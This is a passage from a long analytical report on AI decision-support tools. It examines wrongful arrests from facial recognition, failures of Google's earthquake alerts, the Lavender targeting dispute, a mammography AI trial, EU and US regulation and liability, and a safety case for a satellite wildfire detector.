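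Telling officers that a facial recognition match is only a lead does not always stop them from treating it as a finding, as happened with Brazil's list of cleared farms despite its caveats. After police wrongly arrested Randal Reid on a warrant from a Louisiana sheriff's office, a senior officer there had to remind commanders that a match needs supporting evidence. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that the office later paid Reid $200,000 without admitting fault.

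Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases. The dozen or so known wrongful arrests are only those that came to light, usually because charges collapsed. Mayor told Fortune (2024) that people arrested after a match and a line-up often face strong pressure to plead guilty, especially if they have a criminal record, and a wrongful conviction would look like a success in police records. Detroit agreed to review its cases from 2017 to 2023, which could uncover some wrongful convictions. A count of wrongful arrests also leaves out the crimes that police solved with a correct match. BridgeDetroit reports that only one of the nine searches Detroit police ran in a year produced a lead, but whether that lead was correct matters more than the number of leads.

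### Earthquake alerts in Turkey and Venezuela

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts system uses phones' motion sensors to detect the first, fast-moving waves of an earthquake. It estimates the magnitude and warns people farther away before the stronger waves arrive. The lower alert, "Be Aware", looks like an ordinary notification. The higher one, "Take Action", takes over the screen and sounds a loud alarm even on a silenced phone. The phone's owner then decides what to do. According to The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed*, the system relied on conventional signal-processing rules, and Google is now adding AI models. But a wrong estimate from a neural network would have had the same consequences.

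On 6 February 2023, two earthquakes in south-east Turkey killed more than 55,000 people. The first struck at 04:17, when only the higher alert would have woken people. The magnitude estimates below come from Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes*, and the other figures come from the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*.

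| | True magnitude | Estimate | Take Action alerts | Be Aware alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First earthquake | 7.8 | 4.5–4.9 | 469 | about 500,000 |
| Second earthquake | 7.5 | 6.1–6.3 | 8,158 | just under 4 million |
| First earthquake, later simulation | 7.8 | – | 10 million | 67 million |

Each whole-number increase in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so the first earthquake released over 20,000 times as much energy as the highest estimate implied. The higher alert could have given ten million people up to 35 seconds of warning.

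According to The Decoder, Google later gave three causes. The system used too short a stretch of data to register the earthquake's full strength, many phones supplied unreliable readings, and the weaker alerts made phones vibrate, which added noise to the system's measurements.

How much harm the failure did depends on what it is compared with. Without the system, most people in the area would have been asleep and unwarned, so for them the failure was a lost benefit. Nobody knows how many would have got out of a building in 35 seconds. The system does harm in the stricter sense if people or governments give up other protection because of it. Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, raised this possibility with the BBC, asking whether some countries might decide not to build their own system because Google has one.

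A false account of the system's performance makes that more likely. In 2023 Google told the BBC that the alerts had "performed well", and it took more than two years to publish what had gone wrong. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025), Google's public summary of its research, uses three earthquakes as examples and omits this one. It also reports that the median error of the first magnitude estimate has fallen from 0.50 to 0.25. That is an improvement, but an error of 3 on a single enormous earthquake would hardly change the median.

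The simulation with 10 million alerts is weak evidence too, because Google's researchers had changed the algorithm in response to that earthquake before simulating it. New earthquakes are a fairer test, and the results have been much better. In April 2025, a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck off Marmara Ereğlisi in Turkey. Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* that the system detected it in about five seconds and alerted over 16 million users, with a precision of 99%. Half of the warnings for weak shaking came at least 56 seconds ahead, though people near the source had less time. Recipients were very likely to take cover or warn others.

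Two earthquakes in Venezuela on 24 June 2026, of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5, were closer in size to the ones Google's system had underestimated. Simon (2026) reports in *The smartphone system that detected seismic activity and saved lives in Venezuela* that the system sent 11.4 million alerts, 1.4 million of them at the highest level, between a few seconds and two minutes before the strongest shaking. More than 2,000 people died. Simon writes that the alerts saved "perhaps several hundred people", but she doesn't explain the estimate, and the scientist she interviewed helped to build the system. The Straits Times' *How some Venezuelans' Android smartphones warned of deadly quakes* mentions unverified videos of people leaving buildings after an alert. The alerts very plausibly saved lives, but the number is a guess.

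*Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) covers three years of operation. Of the users who gave feedback, 36% received the alert before the shaking, 28% during it and 23% afterwards. False alarms may do less harm in earthquake warning than in fire detection, where a crew has to drive out. Stogaitis and colleagues report that 79% of people who received an alert but felt no shaking still found it very helpful.

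### Target suggestions in Gaza

Accounts of Israel's targeting software disagree about what it does and how people used it. *'Lavender'*, an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system, also called Lavender, that rated Gaza residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group and at one point marked as many as 37,000 people. The officers said the army had checked a sample of several hundred and found the system right about 90% of the time. They said reviewers then spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

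The Israeli army denied using AI to identify members of armed groups. It described the software as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence sources. It said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the requirements of international law and the army's own rules. The army has acknowledged another system, the Gospel, which recommends targets for analysts to review.

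If the officers are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been wrongly marked. Checking each person's sex could have caught some of the women wrongly marked, but none of the men. If the army is right, the list was a starting point for a proper investigation, and its error rate is weak evidence of who was attacked. To decide between the two accounts, an outside investigator would need records of individual strikes, including what the software produced, how long the review took and what other evidence the analyst consulted. A written rule requiring review does not show what analysts did, just as the rule about leads did not show what police in Detroit did.

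### A trial of AI in breast screening

The best evidence of benefit comes from a randomised trial, which, unlike incident reports, has a comparison group and a known total number of cases. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. With AI, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to consider. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

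*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI group needed 44% fewer readings than the other group. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other (338 and 262 cancers), while false positives were almost equally common in both.

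Some cancers found at screening would never have caused symptoms, so finding more of them is not a benefit in itself. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which appear after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, report 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard double reading group.

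| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers set out to show that AI was not meaningfully worse than two radiologists, and the result supports that, but it doesn't establish that AI prevents interval cancers.

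The higher sensitivity may also overstate the benefit, because every extra cancer found at screening raises it, including any that would never have caused harm. Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 might have appeared at or after a later screening, in which case finding them early could help. Others may be overdiagnoses. Later screening rounds should help to tell these apart. The trial has not shown an effect on deaths.

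Even so, radiologists did almost half as much reading without missing more cancers, a substantial gain where radiologists are scarce. That gain came from the whole arrangement, in which radiologists read every mammogram at least once and the riskiest ones twice. A hospital that used the same software to clear low-scoring mammograms without a human reading them would be running a different system.

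### A risk score that barely changed bail decisions

A tool can also make little difference. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court tested the Public Safety Assessment, which scores how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or commit a new crime if released. In randomly chosen cases, the judge received the scores and a recommendation before setting the conditions of release, and in the rest the judge decided without them.

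Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on how the arrested people later behaved. Under these conditions, a biased or inaccurate score would have done limited harm, and even an excellent one would have done little to help a county reduce unnecessary detention.

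The small average effect may combine changes in opposite directions, as it did for the radiologists who read chest X-rays. Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that the assessment led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men whom it rated as risky. Their data were preliminary, so these differences could be due to chance. If they are real, the assessment affected who had to pay bail but barely changed the overall figures.

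## How does the law treat a tool that only informs?

No single law covers decision-support tools. Their legal treatment depends on what a tool is for and where its maker sells it. The maker may escape regulation because a person makes the final decision, or may face strict regulation anyway, or a court may treat the tool's output as the decision.

### Medical software

In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a way to grade medical software, with Category IV as the most serious grade. The grade depends on how ill the patient is and what the output is for. Software *informs* care if it gathers relevant facts or lists options. It *drives* care if it helps to sort patients by urgency or points to early signs of disease. The highest level of use is to *diagnose or treat*.

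| Patient's condition | Informs | Drives | Diagnoses or treats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Not serious | I | I | II |

A tool that only informs falls into a lower risk category than one that diagnoses the same condition, but not always the lowest. For example, a tool that informs the care of a critically ill patient is in the same category as one that diagnoses a minor complaint.

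Rule 11 of the EU's medical device regulation covers software "intended to provide information which is used to take decisions" about diagnosis or treatment. Because it informs these decisions, the software starts in class IIa on a scale from I to III, so an independent body has to assess the maker before it can sell the product. The software moves to class IIb if the decision could lead to surgery or a serious decline in health, and to class III if it could lead to death or irreversible harm. EU guidance softens this by combining the rule with the international grading, which leaves software that only informs in class IIa even for critical patients. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed new classification rules that would move some software into lower classes.

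The United States went the other way. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from medical device law altogether. The software has to meet four criteria:

1. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), its maker must not intend it to analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
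3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations.
4. It is meant to let the professional "independently review the basis for the recommendations", in the words that Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) quotes, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The first criterion keeps AI for chest X-rays and mammograms under device law, however carefully a radiologist checks the output. The fourth criterion comes closer than anything else in these laws to the argument that a human makes the tool safe, but it depends on what the maker intends the professional to be able to do. A clinician can have everything she needs to review the advice and still follow it when it is wrong, like the nurses in the Ohio State study.

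On 6 January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on the exemption. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* notes that the four criteria are unchanged, but the agency now interprets the third more leniently. According to CITI Program, which trains researchers and health staff, the FDA accepts software that informs or influences a clinician's decision without replacing or directing their judgment. Software that provides a prioritised list of treatment options typically qualifies.

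The FDA had been wary of software that offers a single recommendation. It now says it will not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. Arnold & Porter point out that the FDA does not define that term. The maker will usually decide, while designing the software, whether only one option is appropriate. If the maker is wrong, the doctor sees only a bad option, when a list might have included the right one.

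The revision also removed two considerations that had counted against an exemption. According to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, these were the level of automation, which can lead to automation bias, and the time pressure on the clinician's decision. Both can affect how well the clinician copes when the software is wrong. In the pathology experiment, for example, wrong estimates were further off under time pressure.

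The FDA's change does have a legal argument in its favor. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version thought it imposed conditions arguably not in the statute. They may be right about the statute even if automation bias is a real danger, in which case Congress would have to provide the remedy. But the FDA made it harder to test either argument by issuing the new version without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. On the same day, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness*, the agency withdrew its guidance adopting international principles for the clinical evaluation of medical software.

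### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies well beyond medicine. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is one of certain regulated products, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. It also lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including hiring, credit scoring and the dispatch of emergency services. Makers can still sell high-risk systems but must meet requirements such as those on accuracy and human oversight.

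Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot turn a high-risk system into a low-risk one "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Classification under the second route depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement does not change. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if providing that oversight removed a system from the category.

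Article 6(3), however, exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). To qualify, a system must meet at least one of four conditions, for which the Commission gives examples.

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for |
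| It improves the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in a finished piece of work |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Finding benefit decisions that differ from earlier ones in similar cases |
| It performs a preparatory task | Listing the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim |

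The Commission says that a system does more than a narrow procedural task if it scores or ranks its input, or labels documents as more or less useful. A system that produces a specific recommendation or an evaluation of the case does more than preparatory work. Most decision-support tools do at least one of these things. A tool that ranks job applicants would not qualify for the exemption, even if a manager read every application. A system that profiles people, by using personal data to evaluate things such as their health or reliability, can never qualify.

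A maker can't avoid the high-risk category by splitting a tool into harmless parts. If several modules together materially influence a decision about a person, the Commission treats them as one system. But makers assess their own systems, so a mistaken claim to the exemption may go uncorrected until an authority reviews it.

Three of the Commission's examples concern wildfires, and they show how fine the distinctions can be.

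| What the system does | Status |
|---|---|
| Predicts how a fire will develop, and either triggers the dispatch of crews or clearly recommends where to send them | High-risk |
| Models how fires might spread, with no link to dispatch | Outside the listed use |
| Interprets weather risks before a likely emergency to help set priorities for positioning crews, which analysts and a commander then confirm | Within the listed use, but exempt |

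The exempt example is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own principle that having a human reviewer does not change a system's classification. The Commission exempts the system because it only prepares an assessment that people will make. But a map that ranks valleys by fire risk could largely determine where fire engines wait, and a valley with no engine nearby would suffer if the map were wrong.

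European law may or may not cover a satellite fire detector like NOAA's, depending on what it is sold for. The Commission says that systems which warn of an emergency are covered only if their specific purpose is to help decide when or where to send responders. The rule would probably not cover a detector sold for general monitoring, but it would cover the same detector sold for dispatching crews, even though it would miss the same fires in either use. The satellites designed by Hawkins and colleagues seem closer to the second case because they text alerts straight to the fire service.

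Makers have some incentive to describe their tools vaguely. The European Commission tries to limit this by counting sales materials and instructions as evidence of a tool's purpose. A maker that advertises high-risk uses can't avoid the high-risk rules by forbidding those uses in its terms of service. If a customer changes a tool's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, the customer takes on the provider's obligations. This could happen to a bank that used a map of land clearing to calculate credit scores for individual farmers.

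The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described them as a draft on 12 November 2026.

In July 2026, the EU adopted amendments to the Act known as the Digital Omnibus. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) does not change the test in Article 6(3). A provider that claims the exemption must still document its reasons and register the system in a public EU database, although it now has to supply less information. Dropping the registration requirement would have made mistaken claims much harder to find.

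The amendments also narrow the term "safety component", which matters for AI built into products. AI used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance or convenience no longer counts, unless its failure "would endanger health and safety". The text does not specify whether that includes indirect harm. If a display shows a machine operator that a full tank is empty, it does not injure anyone directly, but it would be strange to conclude that its failure poses no danger.

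The rules for the listed uses will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

### When a score counts as the decision

A maker's intentions matter less under EU data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Companies that supply scores argued that their customers made the decisions.

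In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice held in December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. Someone who had been refused a loan asked the agency to explain its score, and SCHUFA disclosed only general information about its method. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan almost every time the applicant's score was low.

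The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank how the score was produced, and the bank would not know. The agency would know, but could reply that it had made no decision. A Brazilian farmer dealing with a bank, a ministry and a mapping institute is in a similar position, although EU law doesn't apply to him.

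The judgment leaves open how strongly a customer must draw on a score for the rule to apply. A bank that refuses 98% of applicants below a cut-off probably draws on it strongly enough, while one that refuses 60% might not. Finding out requires examining what the bank does with the scores, which the agency may not know. The rule also has exceptions, including for explicit consent, and it protects only people whose personal data the system processes, so it would not cover a false fire alert.

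Rules from California's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, cover a computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" about a job or another employment benefit. They therefore apply to an employer that uses software to rank applicants, even if a manager reads every application and makes the choice.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules cover technology that processes personal information to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules do not apply if a person involved in the decision knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The same employer could therefore be covered by one set of rules but not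 the other.

The privacy agency's definition is stricter than it first appears, because a manager who approves rankings without looking at anything else doesn't count as involved. The definition resembles the requirements for effective oversight that Chiodo and colleagues adopted. But a business can meet all three conditions and still have reviewers who miss most errors, since knowledge, effort and authority did not reliably protect the physicians and radiologists in the experiments. The Civil Rights Council's definition avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the quality of the review, but it also covers many tools that barely affect the outcome.

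### Who pays when information is wrong?

These laws mostly apply before anyone is hurt. After an injury, a court may have to decide whether wrong information can be a defective product. The answer matters because the maker of a defective product can be liable without being negligent, while someone who sues over bad advice usually has to prove negligence.

American courts dealt with this question long before AI, in cases about charts for pilots. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), a federal appeals court considered a 1964 crash near Las Vegas. The pilots had been using a Jeppesen chart that showed the approach to the airport from above and from the side. The figures on it were correct, but the two drawings looked as if they shared a scale, when their scales were very different. A pilot who glanced at the side view could therefore misjudge his distance from high ground. The court treated the chart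 as a product and its graphics as a defect, so Jeppesen was liable for a misreading that its design had made more likely.

In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the same appeals court went further and upheld Jeppesen's liability for an error in the government's data. Jeppesen had accurately reproduced a faulty government procedure for landing at an airport in Alaska, and an aircraft crashed. A company that packages someone else's data for use in the cockpit could therefore be responsible for errors it did not make. By analogy, a firm that turned a public satellite feed into fire alerts might be liable for errors that were already in the feed.

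American courts have not extended product liability to information in general. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia to identify wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product, and distinguished them from charts, which it considered technical tools like a compass. A classifier that shows a dispatcher where a fire is seems closer to the compass. A chatbot that explains how to recognise poisonous mushrooms could plausibly be compared to either the book or the compass.

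The Court of Justice took a narrower view in *Krone* (C-65/20, 2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service separate from the paper it was printed on. The reader could still sue for negligence under national law.

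The EU has since replaced the directive that the Court was interpreting. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. But under its recitals, information such as the content of media files and e-books is not a product.

It is unclear whether the law would treat a decision-support tool's output as part of a product or as information. Suppose a company sells a fire classifier that fails over dry grassland, and somebody dies because no crew came. The family can argue that the software was defective because its purpose was to detect fires. If the company had instead run the classifier itself and sold only a file of fire locations, it could argue that it had supplied information, like the newspaper in *Krone*, even though the error and the death would be the same. Courts will have to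 decide how far the reasoning in *Krone* applies to information that a product generates.

Even where the directive applies, the family would have to show that the defect caused the death, and several people may have made decisions between the two. Courts can presume a causal link in some cases, such as when the technical evidence is excessively difficult to obtain. The directive also prevents a maker from paying an injured person less because a third party contributed to the harm. A patient could therefore claim full compensation from the maker of a defective tool even if the doctor should have noticed the error.

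It would not help a farmer who was refused a loan because of a false flag, since it covers only injury, property damage and loss of data. Many of the indirect harms of information tools are financial, and the victims will need another legal basis for a claim.

### Who takes the blame?

People may blame the person nearest to an accident whatever the law says about the maker. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the human operator of an automated system takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, even if the operator had little control over what happened. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where confusing instruments misled operators who later took much of the blame.

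If Elish is right, leaving the decision to a person can give the tool's maker less reason to reduce errors that someone else will answer for. Investigators who have found someone to blame may also stop looking for faults in the design. Lawton and colleagues describe a version of the same problem in medicine, which they call a "liability sink."

In *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues propose writing down in advance who has which duty and including this in the system's safety case. They cite and reject an argument that gaps in responsibility, where nobody is held responsible, can be welcome because they spare individuals from unfair blame. In their view, unclear responsibility is what exposes people to unfair blame, and it also makes mistakes harder to learn from.

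For a sepsis alert, the developer might have to report the error rates, the hospital to set the threshold, and the nurse to assess each flagged patient. If the hospital sets the threshold so high that the tool fails to flag a patient with sepsis, the record contains no alert that the nurse could have responded to. Ryan and colleagues also distinguish being answerable from being blameworthy. The nurse may have to explain what she did, but a good explanation clears her of blame. They add that people who can show they followed good safety practice have an argument against liability in cases that depend on fault.

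Clear duties should improve care by making someone responsible for each risk before anyone is hurt. This is plausible and consistent with Elish's argument about people who carry responsibility without control, but it works only if the duties match what people can actually do. A rule that the nurse must catch every wrong score would be clear, but it would make her the crumple zone. Ryan and colleagues show how to find missing or misplaced duties by applying their method to a fatal collision with a self-driving car and to a clinical decision-support tool. They do not measure whether people with clearer duties make fewer mistakes.

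How a person uses a tool can also affect how harshly others judge her. In a 2026 experiment, mock jurors considered a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had used AI and missed an abnormality. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result already available, 75% of the jurors found a breach of the duty of care, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it first alone and then again with the AI. The patient's outcome was the same in both cases, so the jurors presumably gave credit for the independent reading.

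A hospital's lawyers might conclude that every radiologist should record an opinion before seeing the AI's. That could be good practice, but participants in the heart-sound experiment often gave up correct first answers after seeing the AI's wrong advice. If radiologists do the same, the rule could protect them in court without making their patients safer, and the second reading would take time they could have spent on other scans.

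## How can a developer show that such a tool is safe enough to act on?

A fire service needs to know before an accident whether it can rely on an alert. Safety engineers answer such questions with a safety case, a written argument that connects each claim about the system to evidence. For example, a developer might claim that a detector finds 95% of fires and offer a test on old images as evidence. The developer then has to explain why those images resemble the ones the satellite will take. Writing this down lets a critic point to the step that fails.

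*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the University of York's method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. Each of the method's six stages produces evidence and part of the safety argument.

| Stage | What the developer has to justify |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which of the whole system's safety requirements the component must meet, and in what setting |
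| 2. Requirements | How those requirements translate into measurable ones for the model |
| 3. Data | That the data cover the conditions of use |
| 4. Learning | The choice of model, and its results on the developer's own tests |
| 5. Verification | That the model meets its requirements on data that its developers did not use |
| 6. Deployment | That it still meets them when it runs inside the real system |

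If a stage fails, the developer may have to return to an earlier one. The guidance also takes the whole system's safety requirements as given. If those requirements are wrong, the system can be unsafe even when the argument for the component is flawless.

Hawkins and colleagues applied all six stages to the wildfire satellites described earlier, which they planned to use over Oregon. They call the result the first fully developed safety case for a machine-learning component, although *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) had already used AMLAS for a car's pedestrian emergency brake. The method requires the same kinds of evidence for both, even though the brake acts by itself and the satellites only send messages.

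### From a fire service's needs to pixels

The developers set four safety requirements to control the system's two hazards, missed fires and false alarms. Because the neural network labels each pixel as fire or not fire, they had to restate the requirements in terms of pixels and image frames.

| Requirement for the alert service | Requirement for the neural network |
|---|---|
| Locate a fire within 200 m of its true position | Mark no point 6 or more pixels (180 m) outside the real fire |
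| Warn the emergency services within 3 hours of the fire's start | None, because the delay depends mainly on how often satellites pass and how fast they can send messages |
| Identify 95% of the active fires that the satellites image | Find 95% of the fires that meet a published set of thresholds for satellite images |
| Raise no more false alerts than the existing service | Report a fire in a frame without one no more than 52 times a month |

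The translation changed some of the meaning. Read literally, the last requirement does not count a false alert if the same frame, which is tens of kilometres across, also contains a real fire. That would happen most often during an outbreak, when a wasted trip does the most harm. The 180-metre limit also leaves only 20 metres for all other sources of error combined. From the planned altitude of 450 kilometres, an error of about 0.0025 degrees in the recorded direction of the camera would use that up. The University of York's *2.2.1.2 Defining understanding requirements* lists as an assumption that the images match the expected location on the ground.

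The figures of 95% and 52 come from FIRMS, NASA's existing fire-detection service. The AMLAS guidance allows developers to use an existing system as their benchmark, but here the benchmark doesn't match the region. FIRMS produces about 52 false detections a month across the United States, out of about 5,000. Oregon covers less than 3% of the country, so an even spread would give it one or two a month. A detector that raised 52 false alerts a month in Oregon alone would meet the requirement and could still be far worse than FIRMS. If the fire service also kept using FIRMS, it would have to handle false alerts from both systems.

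### What the developers left out of scope

The safety case excludes night, desert and sea, as well as fires that are smaller than 30 by 30 metres or too faint to meet the published thresholds. The developers excluded night because they assumed that the satellites would never operate in darkness, and small fires because a fire of 30 by 30 metres fills only one pixel.

These exclusions weaken the promise of a warning within three hours. The satellites can't detect a fire that starts at nine in the evening until the next morning, and a fire that starts from a dropped cigarette doesn't count until it covers 900 square metres. Suppose 100 fires start in a month, 30 of them in the evening or at night, and another 20 are too small to count during their first three hours. A system that just meets its 95% requirement on the remaining 50 will give a timely warning of only 47 or 48 of the 100 fires.

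The University of York's *2.3 Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)* states the requirement more carefully than the published safety case does, limiting the promised warning to a "visible active fire". A dispatcher who doesn't know what "visible" excludes could easily take the absence of a warning to mean that there is no fire.

### What 1,000 tiles can show

The developers trained the network on Landsat-8 satellite images of South America from 2018. They tested it on 1,000 image tiles from the same collection, each 48 pixels square, and found eight misses and no false positives. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the network identified 99.2% of visible active fires.

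But 99.2% is a share of tiles, not of fires. A tile without fire can't contain a missed one, so the share that matters is

sensitivity = 1 − 8 ÷ (number of tiles with fire).

Hawkins and colleagues don't say how many of the tiles contained fire. If 500 did, the sensitivity was 98.4%, but if only 100 did, it was 92%, which fails the requirement. The network needed at least 160 tiles with fire to pass. It probably did pass, because they added extra images with fire to their development data.

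The absence of false positives is weaker evidence than it looks. If the network wrongly reported fire in 0.3% of tiles, a test of 1,000 tiles would find no false positives about 5% of the time, so the test can't rule out a rate of up to about 0.3% with 95% confidence. At that rate, one of the larger images the developers tested, which contained 1,428 tiles, would produce about four false alerts. If only half of the test tiles were free of fire, the upper limit on the rate would double to about 0.6%.

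This is far from the requirement. Covering Oregon once takes about 120,000 tiles. With one pass a day, the network would examine about 3.7 million tiles a month, and 52 false alerts would be one in every 71,000 tiles. To support that rate with 95% confidence, a test that found no false positives would need about 210,000 fire-free tiles.

This calculation treats the tiles as independent, which they are not. *Automating the Wildfire Detection and Scheduling Pipeline with Maneuverable Earth Observation Satellites* (2026) describes false detections that kept recurring over small groups of islands by day and over bright, arid land at night. Both settings are outside the Oregon system's scope, but a shiny roof might likewise set off an alert on every sunny pass, and a random sample of tiles could easily miss that roof. Comparing successive passes removed all but the brightest false detections in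 one example, but a fire service loses time if it waits for another pass.

The scoring was also lenient. The developers compared the area that the network marked as fire-free with the true fire-free area, dividing their overlap by the area that either covered. They counted a false positive only if the result was below 0.99. A tile has 2,304 pixels, so the network could mark 23 of them as burning in a tile with no fire without being charged a false positive. Those pixels cover about two hectares, which is 23 times the size of the smallest fire in scope.

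Finally, an algorithm produced the labels. The University of York warns that some tiles labelled as fire probably contained none, and that later tests revealed false positives.

### Did independent verification close the gap?

For the fifth stage, people from another organisation collected new images, and the developers did not know which ones contained fires. The images came from forest in New Zealand, farmland in North Dakota, Canadian prairie, industrial areas of New England and greater Tokyo, and the amount of cloud varied.

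The network failed on every urban image, with many false detections each time. The only other failure was on an image where it put the fire in the wrong place, for reasons Hawkins and colleagues could not explain.

The urban failures show why this stage is useful. Hawkins and colleagues had noted that the training labels might mark intense heat in cities as fire. A network that learned this mistake would appear correct in an internal test that used the same labels, so images from outside the collection were needed to expose it.

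However, the stage did not establish how often the detector raises false alerts. The verification team varied land type (five kinds), fire (small, large or none) and cloud (three levels), which gives 36 combinations outside cities. Even if the team had tested one image of each and found no false alerts, the true rate could still have been as high as 8% of images. The team also deliberately chose difficult images, which helps to discover kinds of failure but gives a poor estimate of how common they are.

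The team also did not deliberately test fires between 30 and 100 metres long, which include most of the new fires that an early-warning system could realistically catch. The "small" test fires were under 30 metres, too small to be in scope, and the "large" ones were over 100 metres.

The detector was originally meant to cover urban land, and the developers responded to the failures by documenting it as unsuitable for cities. This is legitimate if the fire service knows about the restriction and someone suppresses urban alerts. But it could remove coverage at the edge of a town, where fires are closest to people's houses.

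A mathematical proof can cover some sets of cases that are too large to test in full. *veriFIRE* (2026) checked properties of an industrial wildfire detector, such as whether it could ever be less likely to detect a more intense target. The software settled all 2,011 questions of this kind within five minutes, by proving the property or finding a weakness. Questions about blurred images were much harder. Such proofs can rule out some strange misses, but a fire service can't use them to estimate how many roofs in its county the detector would mistake for fires.

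### One simulated pass over Oregon

The satellites had not been launched, so the developers simulated passes over Oregon for the last stage, using real Landsat-8 images. They had planned to check the detections against FIRMS, but FIRMS had observed the area at a different time, which made it unreliable as reference data. Instead, they inspected the images by eye and judged them by three standards because many cases were ambiguous.

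| Standard | Missed fires | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 |
| Critical | 7 | 96 |

This is better evidence of sensitivity than the internal test, because it counts separate detections instead of tiles. The network made 921 detections in the pass. Even if 96 were false, it found 825 fires and missed 7, a sensitivity of 99%. That figure covers only fires a person could see in the same images.

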